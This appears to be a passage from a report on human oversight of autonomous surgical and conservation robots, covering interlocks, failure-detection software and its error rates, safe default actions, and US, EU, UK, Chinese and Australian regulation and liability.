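Because people are slow and sometimes inattentive, engineers add automatic safeguards. These are mechanisms separate from the policy that limit or stop the robot when a set condition is breached. The simplest set a maximum for a physical quantity:

- **Speed limits** reduce how far the robot can travel before someone reacts.
- **Position limits** keep an instrument inside a permitted region or close to its entry point in the body.
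- **Joint limits** stop an arm before it reaches the end of its range or a configuration in which it can't move properly.
- **Force limits** stop the robot when it pushes too hard. They need a sensor in the right place. A motor outside the body also has to overcome friction along the whole length of a catheter, so its readings are a poor guide to the force at the tip.

An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions hold. In the rabbit experiment, Yee and colleagues required five conditions before the robot could apply electric current:

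1. The policy's output for the current was above a set threshold.
2. The policy had requested the current twice in a row.
3. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
4. The system was armed.
5. A separate interlock under the operator's control allowed it.

The jaw condition is meant to stop the robot from burning tissue with an open instrument, and it worked as intended. The jaws were closed at all 108 moments when the log recorded current under the policy's control. But none of the automatic conditions checks what is between the jaws. The first two only filter the policy's own output, so a policy that consistently mistook bowel for the appendix would satisfy them, and only the surgeon could have caught the mistake.

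Before using the policy on a live animal, the team also tested it on recordings, with a limit of 5% for wrong firings and 30% for missed ones. The policy's actual rates were 1.9% and 3.2%. The stricter limit on wrong firings makes sense because the surgeon can easily add a missing burn but can't reverse a wrong one.

In the fourth rabbit, a joint limit stopped the arm at the handover. The surgeon had a chance to catch such problems because the procedure included comparing the instruments' starting state with the range seen in the training recordings. In two of the three successful operations, the team went ahead with only four of the six readings within that range, so a strict interlock based on this check would have blocked both.

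A shaft strayed more than the permitted 5 millimetres from its entry point only while a person was moving the arms by remote control, so such safeguards can be as useful for human operators as for a policy.

Physical limits cannot catch a wrong decision that the robot carries out gently, such as clipping the wrong tube at normal speed and with normal force.

### Software that detects failures

Some researchers have therefore built software that monitors procedures for signs of failure. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained theirs only on successful demonstrations. It learns to predict what the camera should show a moment later from recent images and the robot's commands. It then computes a score that rises as the actual image differs more from the prediction. The team set the alarm threshold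 at the highest score in 19 successful runs of each task. If later successful runs resemble those 19, at most about one in 20 should cause a false alarm.

Tests of the detector covered four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real da Vinci research robot with artificial tissue, and included 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of the successful runs. With a fixed camera farther away, it raised no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of the failures.

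| Type of failure | Example | Caught with wrist camera | Caught with fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | The robot drops the needle | 96.7% | 24.4% |
| Positioning | The ring is not lined up with the post | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Disturbance of the scene | The tissue shifts unexpectedly | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Sensing or movement | Blood covers the lens | 99.0% | 55.0% |

The researchers caused 230 of the failures on purpose, for instance by opening the gripper or freezing the camera image. With the wrist camera, the detector caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced by itself. The lower figure is the better guide to real use, and it means the detector would miss about one failure in eight. Most surgical robots have no wrist camera, and an ordinary endoscope may give results closer to those of the fixed camera.

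With the wrist camera, the alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was under half a second for a dropped needle but 3.4 seconds when the robot started from an unfamiliar arrangement. The supervisor's reaction time adds to this delay.

An alarm is more useful if it comes before the failure. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such an alarm for a robot that steers a catheter through the veins of the brain, along a route doctors use to implant electrodes. They trained software to estimate the probability that an attempt would fail within the next 20 control steps, and set it to display a warning at 50%. In simulation, it warned before 205 of 206 failures and raised false alarms in 16 of 794 successful attempts. The warnings typically came 2.9 to 3.6 seconds before the failure,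 enough time for an attentive supervisor to act.

The results were much less clear on the real robot. In 20 runs through printed models of the veins, the estimated risk rose before the six failures, but it also rose during many of the 14 successes. In the successful runs, the average estimate was above the warning threshold for much of the later part of the route's first section, so a supervisor would soon have learned to ignore the warnings.

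Robertshaw and colleagues attribute this to differences between simulated and real movement, timing and tracking. The near-perfect simulation score may also be partly due to one of the software's inputs, a measure of how far each attempt had progressed. If this measure reflected elapsed time, and many simulated failures were timeouts, the software could have predicted those failures from how long the attempt had run.

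### Missed failures and false alarms

Lowering an alarm threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The right balance depends on how often the robot fails. The next table applies Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera rates to 1,000 runs by robots of different reliability.

| Share of runs in which the robot fails | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
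|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 287 | 13 | 18 | 94% |
| 5% | 48 | 2 | 24 | 67% |
| 1% | 10 | Fewer than 1 | 25 | 28% |

As the robot improves and fails less often, most alarms will be false, even if the detector stays the same. False alarms also add up over a long procedure. If each of 17 tasks had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 35% of operations would have at least one. The 2.5% is uncertain because it comes from only two false alarms in 80 runs (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 8.7%).

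A false alarm does harm if the response to it spoils a procedure that was going well. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, measured this with a simulated household robot. The robot's policy completed 115 of 200 tasks alone, and 141 when a second AI system supervised it and stepped in when progress stalled. With supervision, the robot completed 37 of the 85 tasks it had failed alone, but failed 11 of the 115 it had completed.

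If *b* is the policy's own success rate, *r* the share of its successes that survive supervision and *s* the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues, the overall success rate is

*br* + (1 − *b*)*s*

The supervisor preserved 90.4% of successes (*r*) and rescued 43.5% of failures (*s*), which raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. At the same rates, a policy that succeeded 95% of the time would fall to about 88%, because the supervisor would have more successes to spoil and fewer failures to rescue. The formula also applies to human supervisors. A supervisor who improves a weak policy may make a strong one worse, so developers have to measure the effect again each time they improve the policy.

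Intervention does not always correct a detected failure. In a separate check of 35 failed attempts at individual steps, 22 still did not reach their goal after the supervisor intervened.

### Why stopping can be unsafe inside a patient

An industrial robot can usually stop safely when something goes wrong, but a surgical instrument can harm the patient even when it is still. The patient keeps breathing, so tissue moves against the instrument or pulls on its closed jaws. A vessel the robot has already cut keeps bleeding. Opening the jaws is not a safe general rule either, because they may be holding a vessel shut.

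Withdrawing the instrument has similar problems. Robertshaw and colleagues programmed their robot to pull back the guidewire automatically if the estimated risk stayed above 80% for six control steps. They did not compare this with leaving the wire in place, and they caution that pulling back could lengthen the procedure, rub the wire repeatedly against the vessel wall or interrupt an attempt that would have recovered. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, one of the copilot runs failed because the software pulled the wire out.

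The safe response to a failure depends on the stage of the operation. Before contact with tissue, the robot can stop. While it is cutting with electric current, it should switch off the current first and leave the decision about the jaws to the surgeon. If it is halfway through placing a clip, finishing the movement may be safer than abandoning it. Developers need to define and test a response for each stage, including how the surgeon regains control.

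### Supervising a robot under water without a live link

Communication is often the main obstacle to supervising conservation robots. Radio waves fade within a few metres in seawater, so an untethered robot cannot send live video from a reef. Sound travels much farther but carries little data. At 5 kilobits per second, for example, a 20-kilobyte photograph takes about half a minute to arrive, while COTSbot completes an injection in about five seconds.

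A cable like the one in COTSbot's early trials solves this, but it ties the robot to a boat and can snag on coral. The robot could instead send a photograph, wait beside the starfish and inject only after a person approves. Starfish move slowly enough for this to work, though each wait uses battery power. This gives the person control over the irreversible step. Clinicians in the study by Fischer and colleagues similarly did best when they controlled the timing of the wire's advance.

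If neither is practical, people can limit the harm the robot can do between checks. If COTSbot's operators loaded 20 doses instead of 200 and reviewed the photographs of all 20 targets before reloading, a systematic mistake could kill at most 20 animals. A single review would also usually reveal frequent mistakes. If one injection in ten went into the wrong animal, a batch of 20 would contain at least one such mistake 88% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). If the rate were one in 100, this would fall to 18%, so operators would have to combine the results of many batches.

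Interlocks can also do some of the supervisor's checks. An interlock could prevent a robot from injecting a starfish unless the detector identifies one in several images in a row, the camera was at the right height when it took them, and the robot is inside its permitted area. A detector that consistently mistakes another species for a starfish would meet the first condition, so a person still needs to check the photographs.

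### One operator for several robots

Conservation programs would save little labour if every robot needed its own supervisor. The number of robots one person can oversee depends on how often each robot needs attention and for how long. Divers on the Great Barrier Reef killed about 3.7 starfish per hour of underwater work in 2025–26. If a robot found starfish at the same rate and an operator took 30 seconds to approve each kill, one robot would need less than two minutes of the operator's time per hour, and ten robots would need about 18 minutes.

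The operator's workload depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. If the software proposed six other objects for every real starfish, each robot would need about 13 minutes of attention an hour, and four robots would take up nearly all of the operator's time. An operator who rejects six of every seven proposals for hours may also start to judge them carelessly.

An operator can leave approval requests in a queue, but not emergencies. If each of ten robots needed urgent help 2% of the time, there would be a 17% chance that at least one other robot needed help while the operator was dealing with the first. This assumes that robots get into trouble independently, but a storm or a patch of cloudy water could affect all ten at once. Each robot therefore needs a safe action that it can take by itself while it waits for help.

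### Safe default actions

A default action is what a robot does if it loses contact, detects a fault or cannot identify what it sees. For a robot that kills pests, withholding the dose is nearly always right, because a pest that survives can be dealt with later. The choice is less obvious for other conservation robots. The table gives a reasonable default for each type and its possible drawbacks.

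| Robot | Default action | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starfish robot | Withhold the dose, retract the needle, move clear of the coral and surface | A starfish survives; boats may hit the robot |
| Felixer | Do not fire; keep the photograph | A cat escapes but may return |
| Boat releasing coral larvae | Stop the pumps and hold position or return | The larvae may die before anyone can release them |
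| Drone following animals | Stop following and leave by a route set beforehand | Lost footage |
| Underwater glider | Surface and report its position | Ships may hit it |

Surfacing is a good default for an underwater robot after a failure because it restores contact with people and makes the robot easier to recover. Ideally, the robot should be able to surface even if its computer has failed. A common solution is a weight that drops when the power fails, so that the robot floats up. If the robot is under an overhang or a busy shipping route, it may be safer for it to move away before surfacing.

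Hovering above a nesting colony prolongs the disturbance, even though it seems a natural default for a drone. Stopping the larvae boat protects the reef from a badly placed release, but it can waste a batch of larvae, which corals produce on only a few nights a year. The boat's operators could reduce that risk by keeping a person nearby who can release the larvae by hand.

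## Legal requirements for surgical robots

Before a company can sell a surgical robot, a regulator or a government-designated assessment body usually has to accept that the robot is safe enough for a stated use. Testing the robot on patients before then requires separate permission. Under device law in the United States and the European Union, how much evidence the company needs depends mainly on the robot's purpose and risk, and neither body of law has a scale of autonomy. A robot that takes over some of a surgeon's decisions therefore faces stricter requirements only if this gives it a new purpose or creates a different kind of risk.

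### Three routes to the US market

The FDA places medical devices in class I, II or III, from the lowest risk to the highest. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a surgical robot can reach the market by three main routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already lawfully on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
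| De Novo classification | No comparable device exists and the risk is low to moderate | Controls such as required tests, labelling and training give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The device is in class III, because its risk is high and such controls are not enough | Scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, gives that assurance for this particular device |

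A new kind of device starts in class III by default. Its maker can use the De Novo route if the FDA agrees that controls can manage the risk. AquaBeam, the waterjet for prostate tissue, reached the market this way in 2017. The FDA put it in class II, with conditions that include clinical testing and training for doctors. Later makers of similar waterjets can use 510(k) and compare their devices with AquaBeam, so the evidence the FDA requires for the first device also influences what it requires for later ones.

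Most surgical robots were authorised in the US through the 510(k) pathway, but a growing number have used the De Novo pathway. In *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, every robot with US authorisation had obtained it through 510(k).

### Why an older device is a poor comparison

To obtain 510(k) clearance, the maker must show that the new device has the same intended use as an older device, called the predicate. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

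Suppose a company adds software that lets a remotely controlled robot clip the gallbladder's duct by itself. The intended use may look unchanged, because surgeons already clip ducts with the older robot, but the safety questions are different. The main one for the older robot is whether its instruments accurately follow the surgeon's hands. For the new one, the FDA would also need to know how often the software mistakes another tube for the duct and whether a surgeon can stop it in time. The older robot's record contains no evidence on either question, which is a good reason to review the new function through De Novo or premarket approval.

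A company could also reach the same function in smaller steps. It might first get clearance for a robot that keeps a saw in the right plane, then for one that corrects the saw's angle, then for one that pushes the saw forward. Each robot would resemble the one before it, but the last would do work that the first left to the surgeon.

Any gaps in the evidence for the older device also weaken the comparison. If nobody knows how often the older robot injures patients, showing that the new one is equivalent does not show that its injury rate is acceptable. Most 510(k) submissions contain no clinical data, although the FDA can ask for it. *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems* examined 30 studies, of which only six took place at more than one centre.

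The FDA authorises a device for a stated use but does not regulate how doctors practise. A surgeon may use a cleared robot for another operation, although the maker may not promote that use. The robot's operating conditions therefore bind the surgeon only if the software, the hospital or a court enforces them.

### Testing a robot on patients

Some authorisations require clinical data, but a company can't ordinarily supply an unauthorised robot to hospitals. An investigational device exemption allows the robot to be used in a clinical study to collect these data. If the device poses a significant risk, as an autonomous surgical robot almost certainly would, both the FDA and an ethics board must approve the study.

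The application contains the study plan, earlier laboratory and animal results, a risk analysis, the surgeons' agreements and the patient consent form. The FDA has 30 days to respond. During the study, the company must report unexpected serious harm from the device within ten working days of learning of it and stop any part of the study that poses an unreasonable risk.

The FDA allows early feasibility studies to begin before a device's design is final, usually with fewer than ten patients. Even ten operations without a serious injury would be compatible with a serious injury rate of up to 26% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). These studies can reveal that a procedure is unworkable, but they are too small to show that serious injuries are rare.

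Learned policies complicate these studies. A company that retrains its policy mid-study may need new FDA approval if the change is significant, and its results will then come from two different policies. Pooling those results could make the final version look better tested than it is.

### The Florida operation

On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel operated from AdventHealth Celebration, near Orlando, to remove the prostate of a 66-year-old man 35 miles away at AdventHealth Minneola. Hospital officials describe the operation as the first reported robotic telesurgery between two US hospitals, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away*. Another surgeon, Marcio Moschovas, stayed beside the patient with a team that could intervene.

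Patel directed the instruments throughout, so this was remote control. It still took place under an investigational device exemption, which is not FDA clearance or approval. Because the robot, MicroPort MedBot's Toumai, was itself investigational, its makers would have needed an exemption even for a study with the surgeon in the same room. The case therefore does not show that the FDA requires an exemption merely because of distance.

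Operating from a distance adds risks that the researchers have to study, including connection failures and cyberattacks. In an operation from London on a patient in Gibraltar earlier in the year, the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's was only 0.06 seconds. A short delay does not help if the connection fails, and the safeguard in that case is the surgeon beside the patient.

The Florida team had previously performed ten such operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola. Even if none of the 11 operations had failed seriously, the failure rate could still be as high as about 24%. AdventHealth says the Florida case can't establish the technology's wider safety or effectiveness. WSVN (2026) reports that Patel wants to train others and expand to more of Florida, other states and eventually other countries.

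An autonomous robot would still need a surgeon at the bedside in case the equipment failed, and that surgeon would also have to recognise when the software made a wrong decision. No one had to do this in Florida, because Patel controlled the instruments himself.

### Updating a learned policy after approval

A manufacturer must normally submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits machines that change every few years, but a company could retrain a robot's control policy every month, and any retraining might change how the robot behaves in a rare situation.

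In 2022 Congress created a way to approve some updates in advance, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application for the original device. If the FDA authorises it, the maker can later carry out the listed changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI describes three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the policy on recordings from more patients.
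- **Modification protocol.** The maker states how it will collect data, retrain and test the software, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will release the update.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

A plan's value depends on the test that each new version has to pass. In the simulated appendectomies by Yee and colleagues, the policy version with the lowest prediction error was the least safe. A company whose plan accepted updates on prediction error alone could release increasingly unsafe versions without another FDA review. A sound plan for a surgical robot would require tests in which the new policy controls the instruments, with separate limits for severe errors.

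The plan must also keep the device within its intended use. Retraining a policy to recognise a duct in more patients might meet this requirement. Letting the software place each clip without the surgeon's approval probably would not, because the original evidence was for a system in which a person made that decision.

### European device classes and clinical evidence

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into four classes by risk, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves. Devices in higher classes must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to check devices. *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems* found that all four of the remotely controlled robots it examined were in class IIb. The six robots that share the physical work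 with a surgeon ranged from class I to IIb.

A more autonomous robot could fall into class III under the MDR rule for treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The MDR's examples are automated external defibrillators and closed-loop systems, which adjust treatment according to their own measurements. A robot that finds a duct and decides by itself to clip it resembles these devices, but whether recognising anatomy counts as diagnosis is debatable.

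A device's class affects how much patients and surgeons can find out about it. Makers of class III devices and implants must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but makers of most surgical robots need not. A class III device also normally needs its own clinical investigation.

All devices need a clinical evaluation, and some makers can use data from an equivalent device. The two devices must have similar technical, biological and clinical characteristics, and the technical characteristics include software algorithms. A maker would therefore struggle to use results from a remotely controlled robot as evidence for one that runs a learned policy, even if the arms and instruments were identical.

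These rules may soon change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed letting makers rely more on published literature and on laboratory or computer-based tests, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). It also proposed replacing the five-year limit on certificates with continuing reviews based on risk. Computer-based tests could be a weak substitute for physical tests of surgical robots. For example, the guidewire policy that Fischer and colleagues tested did far worse on a real robot than in simulation.

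The European Parliament's health committee backed a version of the reform on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to three, with six abstentions, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee's version would allow some device updates without a complete new assessment. The full Parliament planned to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with member states. TÜV-Verband, a German testing association whose members include companies that earn money from independent checks, warned that fewer such checks could put patients at risk.

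### Which AI Act duties apply, and when

The EU's AI Act adds requirements to those of the MDR. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if the device needs an assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of high-risk AI.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to **2 August 2028**. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment have a different new date, 2 December 2027. In late 2026, therefore, the high-risk duties do not yet bind makers of surgical robots.

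The Omnibus kept medical devices in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, which lists the product laws that apply alongside the high-risk requirements. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Parliament had proposed moving them to Section B, which would have removed most of the Act's direct effect on them. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI obtained an exemption while medical devices did not.

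Three details of the amended Act could matter to the maker of an autonomous robot:

- **Overlaps.** By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because device law already protects patients equally well. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes human oversight among the requirements it may limit, as long as overall protection does not fall.
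- **Minor features.** Software used only for convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A recital, or explanatory passage, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that being built into a regulated product is not enough to give software a safety function. Automatic camera control may look like a convenience, but if the camera turned away during heavy bleeding, the patient could be in danger. It would therefore probably still count.
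- **Robots already on sale.** High-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A robot launched in early 2028 could avoid the new requirements for years if its maker changed little.

The separate reform of the MDR could still move medical devices out of Section A. The Commission's proposal would make this change but require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed device rules, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. The Parliament's health committee also wants to remove duplicate requirements, while keeping rules on documentation and human oversight for hospitals that use high-risk devices.

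Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. For autonomous surgery, however, the AI Act adds to device law. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use, but it has no general requirement for human oversight as detailed as the AI Act's.

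### What human oversight has to achieve

That duty is in Article 14. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match the system's risk, its level of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
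2. stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

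A stop button alone would not satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act during surgery, because a robot that stops inside a patient is not necessarily in a safe state. For human oversight to be effective, the maker would have to test whether surgeons can trigger a safe response in time at each stage of the operation. If the robot can complete an irreversible step before a surgeon can react, the maker would need to slow the robot down or require approval before that step.

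Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the robot, but it does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no maximum reaction time or minimum success rate for the supervisor. Notified bodies will have to judge what "effectively" means for each robot, using standards that were not ready when the EU postponed these requirements.

The Act also has a partial counterpart to the American change control plans. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the maker specified in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. The MDR's own rules on changes still apply.

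### The United Kingdom and China

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which also have four risk classes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the market, and independent approved bodies assess the riskier devices. Great Britain still accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. A company that wants to test an unauthorised robot on patients must obtain an ethics committee's approval and notify the MHRA, which can object. The UK has no general AI law equivalent to the AI Act.

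China has three classes of medical device, and its National Medical Products Administration generally puts systems that control surgical instruments in the highest. The maker needs national registration, based on product testing and a clinical evaluation, and significant changes require an amended registration. Authorisation in one country does not automatically carry over to another. The Toumai surgical robot, for instance, is on sale in China but was still investigational in Florida.

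### Standards for risk and autonomy

Laws state what makers must achieve, and technical standards describe how to work towards it. Makers can usually choose another method, but following a recognised standard makes it easier to persuade a regulator that they have met the law's requirements.

| Document | Subject | What the maker does |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Risk management for all medical devices | Identifies hazards, estimates and reduces their risks, judges what remains and keeps checking after the device is on sale |
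| IEC 80601-2-77 | Safety of robotically assisted surgical equipment | Identifies the functions whose loss would be dangerous and tests the robot, its instruments and its connections to other equipment against specific hazards |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Medical equipment with a degree of autonomy | Works out which functions the machine performs and how this affects the operator, the risks and the tests needed |

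ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. One way to estimate the likelihood is to multiply the chance that a dangerous situation arises by the chance that it then leads to harm. For a supervised robot, the second chance depends on how often the surgeon stops its errors. Suppose a robot chose the wrong tube in 0.5% of gallbladder operations. If the surgeon stopped it three times out of four, 0.125% of patients would be injured, fewer than the 0.23% whose bile ducts are injured in ordinary keyhole surgery. If the surgeon stopped it only half the time, 0.25% would be injured, slightly more than in ordinary surgery.

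ISO 14971 also ranks ways of reducing risk. Makers should first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as interlocks, and only then rely on warnings and training. A plan that depends on the surgeon noticing a mistake relies heavily on warnings and training, the weakest of the three. The standard does not set an acceptable injury rate. The maker sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and the regulator or notified body decides whether to accept them.

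IEC 80601-2-77 is the standard most specific to surgical robots, but it covers equipment safety and does not test surgical judgement. A robot could still clip the wrong duct even if it moved smoothly, survived a power failure and held its instruments securely.

IEC TR 60601-4-1 addresses autonomy most directly. It separates generating, selecting, executing and monitoring options, so a manufacturer can state who or what does each. It is a technical report that provides guidance, so a manufacturer can't be certified as complying with it, and it doesn't specify how much autonomy is acceptable.

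### Whether autonomous surgery has its own rules

The US device statute, the MDR and the AI Act contain no separate requirements for autonomous surgery. The AI Act comes closest by tying human oversight to the level of autonomy, but it does so for all high-risk AI.

The FDA is planning its December workshop and, as Kelly reported, has issued draft guidance for surgical robots. Even final guidance describes only the FDA's current thinking and does not bind manufacturers. Until the FDA adopts specific requirements, a company can ask the agency before a trial which tests it would expect, and the answer may differ between robots.

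### Who answers for harm

A patient injured by an autonomous robot could have claims against the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer. Permission to sell the robot does not determine which of them is responsible.

The surgeon is liable for negligence, which means falling below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon. That could include choosing an unsuitable patient, approving a bad plan or ignoring an obvious mistake. The hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures, such as poor maintenance or letting an untrained surgeon use the robot. The maker may be liable for a defect in the robot's design or manufacture, or for failing to warn of a known danger.

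Courts have already had to divide responsibility in cases involving remotely controlled robots. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a patient suffered serious complications after a da Vinci prostate operation, the surgeon's first without an experienced colleague overseeing him. The Washington Supreme Court held that the maker had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, as well as the surgeon. For an autonomous robot, such warnings might have to cover the situations in which its control policy fails and how quickly a supervisor must respond.

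In the United States, a device's route to market also affects whether patients can sue its maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the stricter review, blocks many state-law claims about a device's design or labelling. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims over a 510(k) device, partly because that route examines equivalence to an existing device more than safety. Premarket approval may therefore protect a maker from lawsuits and deprive patients of a possible source of compensation.

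The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the maker can be liable without having been negligent. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove a defect or its link to the injury, a court can presume either one, provided the patient shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut the presumption. National law still governs negligence claims against surgeons and hospitals, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal for separate rules on AI liability.

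It is still unclear which of a robot's errors a supervising surgeon is legally responsible for catching. If the robot completes a wrong cut in half a second, no surgeon could have stopped it, but a court might ask whether it was reasonable to start the robot. If the surgeon had ten seconds and did nothing, the maker could blame the surgeon, and the surgeon could reply that the maker's alarm did not sound. Courts normally compare a surgeon with competent colleagues, but there is no established practice for supervising a robot that runs a learned policy. If a surgeon overrides the robot and injures the patient, a court might instead ask whether the surgeon should have let the robot continue.

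Records of who was in control, what the camera showed and when the alarm sounded can settle some of these disputes. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and hospitals to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Logs can't settle disputes about which company is responsible for a product, such as the one over Acclarent's role in the TruDi lawsuits.

Remote operations add another surgeon and often another hospital. Both hospitals are in Florida and belong to AdventHealth, which keeps the legal position fairly simple. If the surgeon and patient were in different countries, a court would first have to decide which country's law applied, and the surgeon might need a licence where the patient was. A contract between the hospitals and the robot's maker can divide the costs of a claim in advance, but it can't by itself take away the patient's right to sue.

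## Permits and legal requirements for conservation robots

In Australia, the United States and the European Union, separate authorities each judge one part of a conservation robot's job. No authority there appears to approve the robot's autonomy as a whole, in the way a device regulator approves a surgical robot for a stated use. The table shows how Australia divides these responsibilities.

| Part of the job | Who decides | What they mainly consider |
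|---|---|---|
| Working in the Great Barrier Reef's marine parks | Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority and the Queensland government | Who may kill which animals, where and by what method |
| Using a poison | Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA), then the states | Which product, for which pest, and who may use it |
| Moving through water | Australian Maritime Safety Authority | Safety of people, other vessels and the environment |
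| Flying | Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) | Safety of people and other aircraft |
| Affecting threatened species | Federal and state environment authorities | The project's likely effect on the species |

### A starfish-injecting robot on the Great Barrier Reef

Anyone who wants to run a starfish control program in the marine park needs a permit first. The template permit from the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority does not mention robots, but several of its conditions would affect one:

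- Someone must attend the equipment "at all times", and the permit holder must remove it at the end of each visit.
- The permit holder may use only products and concentrations that the authority has endorsed.
- The work must stay at least 50 metres from other park users.
- The permit holder must record every starfish killed and hand over the records within 21 days of a request.
- The permit holder must report any known incident that harms or could harm the ecosystem, without delay.

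The attendance condition comes closest to a rule about autonomy, but the permit does not define "attended". The researchers who approved each injection in COTSbot's early trials were clearly attending the robot. A robot working out of contact at depth might not meet the condition, even with its boat overhead. Its operator would have to ask the authority to interpret or change the condition.

The record-keeping condition would not reveal wrong injections. If the robot mistook another animal for a starfish and injected it, its log would show one more starfish killed. The operator would not know to report the mistake unless a person checked the photographs.

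For the removal of coral-eating *Drupella* snails, the same template requires people who are trained and proficient at identifying the animal. The starfish conditions contain no such requirement for divers or robots.

Stricter terms have a precedent. When Oakford Offshore tested its remotely controlled injection vehicle in 2016, its permit required on-site environmental supervision during the first trial, according to Dunn. The company also had to work in an area selected for it.

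The bile salts the robot injects may need separate approval. The APVMA registers pest-control chemicals nationally, and the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Example Routine Permit Recreational COTS Drupella* states that a marine park permit does not replace other laws. An operator would therefore have to confirm with the APVMA that the bile salts have any required registration or permit.

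The robot may also count as a vessel. Australian law defines the word broadly enough to include uncrewed and underwater craft, which come under the same rules as other vessels, according to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Autonomous vessels in Australia*. *Autonomous Maritime Vessels*, a note by the law firm Cowell Clarke, lists a certificate of survey and a certificate of operation among the requirements. The ordinary rules also cover crewing, so the owner of a small underwater robot may need an exemption. The maritime authority decides exemptions case by case, and the owner must show that the arrangement would not endanger people or vessels.

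The authority's guidance, last updated in August 2022, states that autonomous vessels must be as safe as crewed ones and that the owner or master is responsible for their safety. In the guidance, the authority also promises a new approach to replace the reliance on exemptions.

Developers can avoid some of this paperwork at a test range near Townsville. MarineLink's *Australia Creates Permit-Free, Autonomous Marine Tech Test Area* (2023) reports that the maritime authority agreed to five years of permit-free testing there for uncrewed vessels up to 12 metres long. The agreement helps developers test navigation, but it does not determine whether a robot may inject starfish on a reef.

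### How Australia authorised the Felixer

Australia regulates the Felixer mainly as a way of applying poison. NAILSMA's *Baiting and Shooting Feral Cats* (2025), a fact sheet from an Indigenous land-management alliance, classes it as a form of ground baiting.

The New South Wales EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* covers cartridges applied by a Felixer whose only active ingredient is 1080 and which the APVMA has registered or allowed under a permit. This definition does not include how the device recognises a cat, so the same cartridge would still fit it if the maker replaced the laser rule with a trained image classifier, although the device's mistakes might be quite different.

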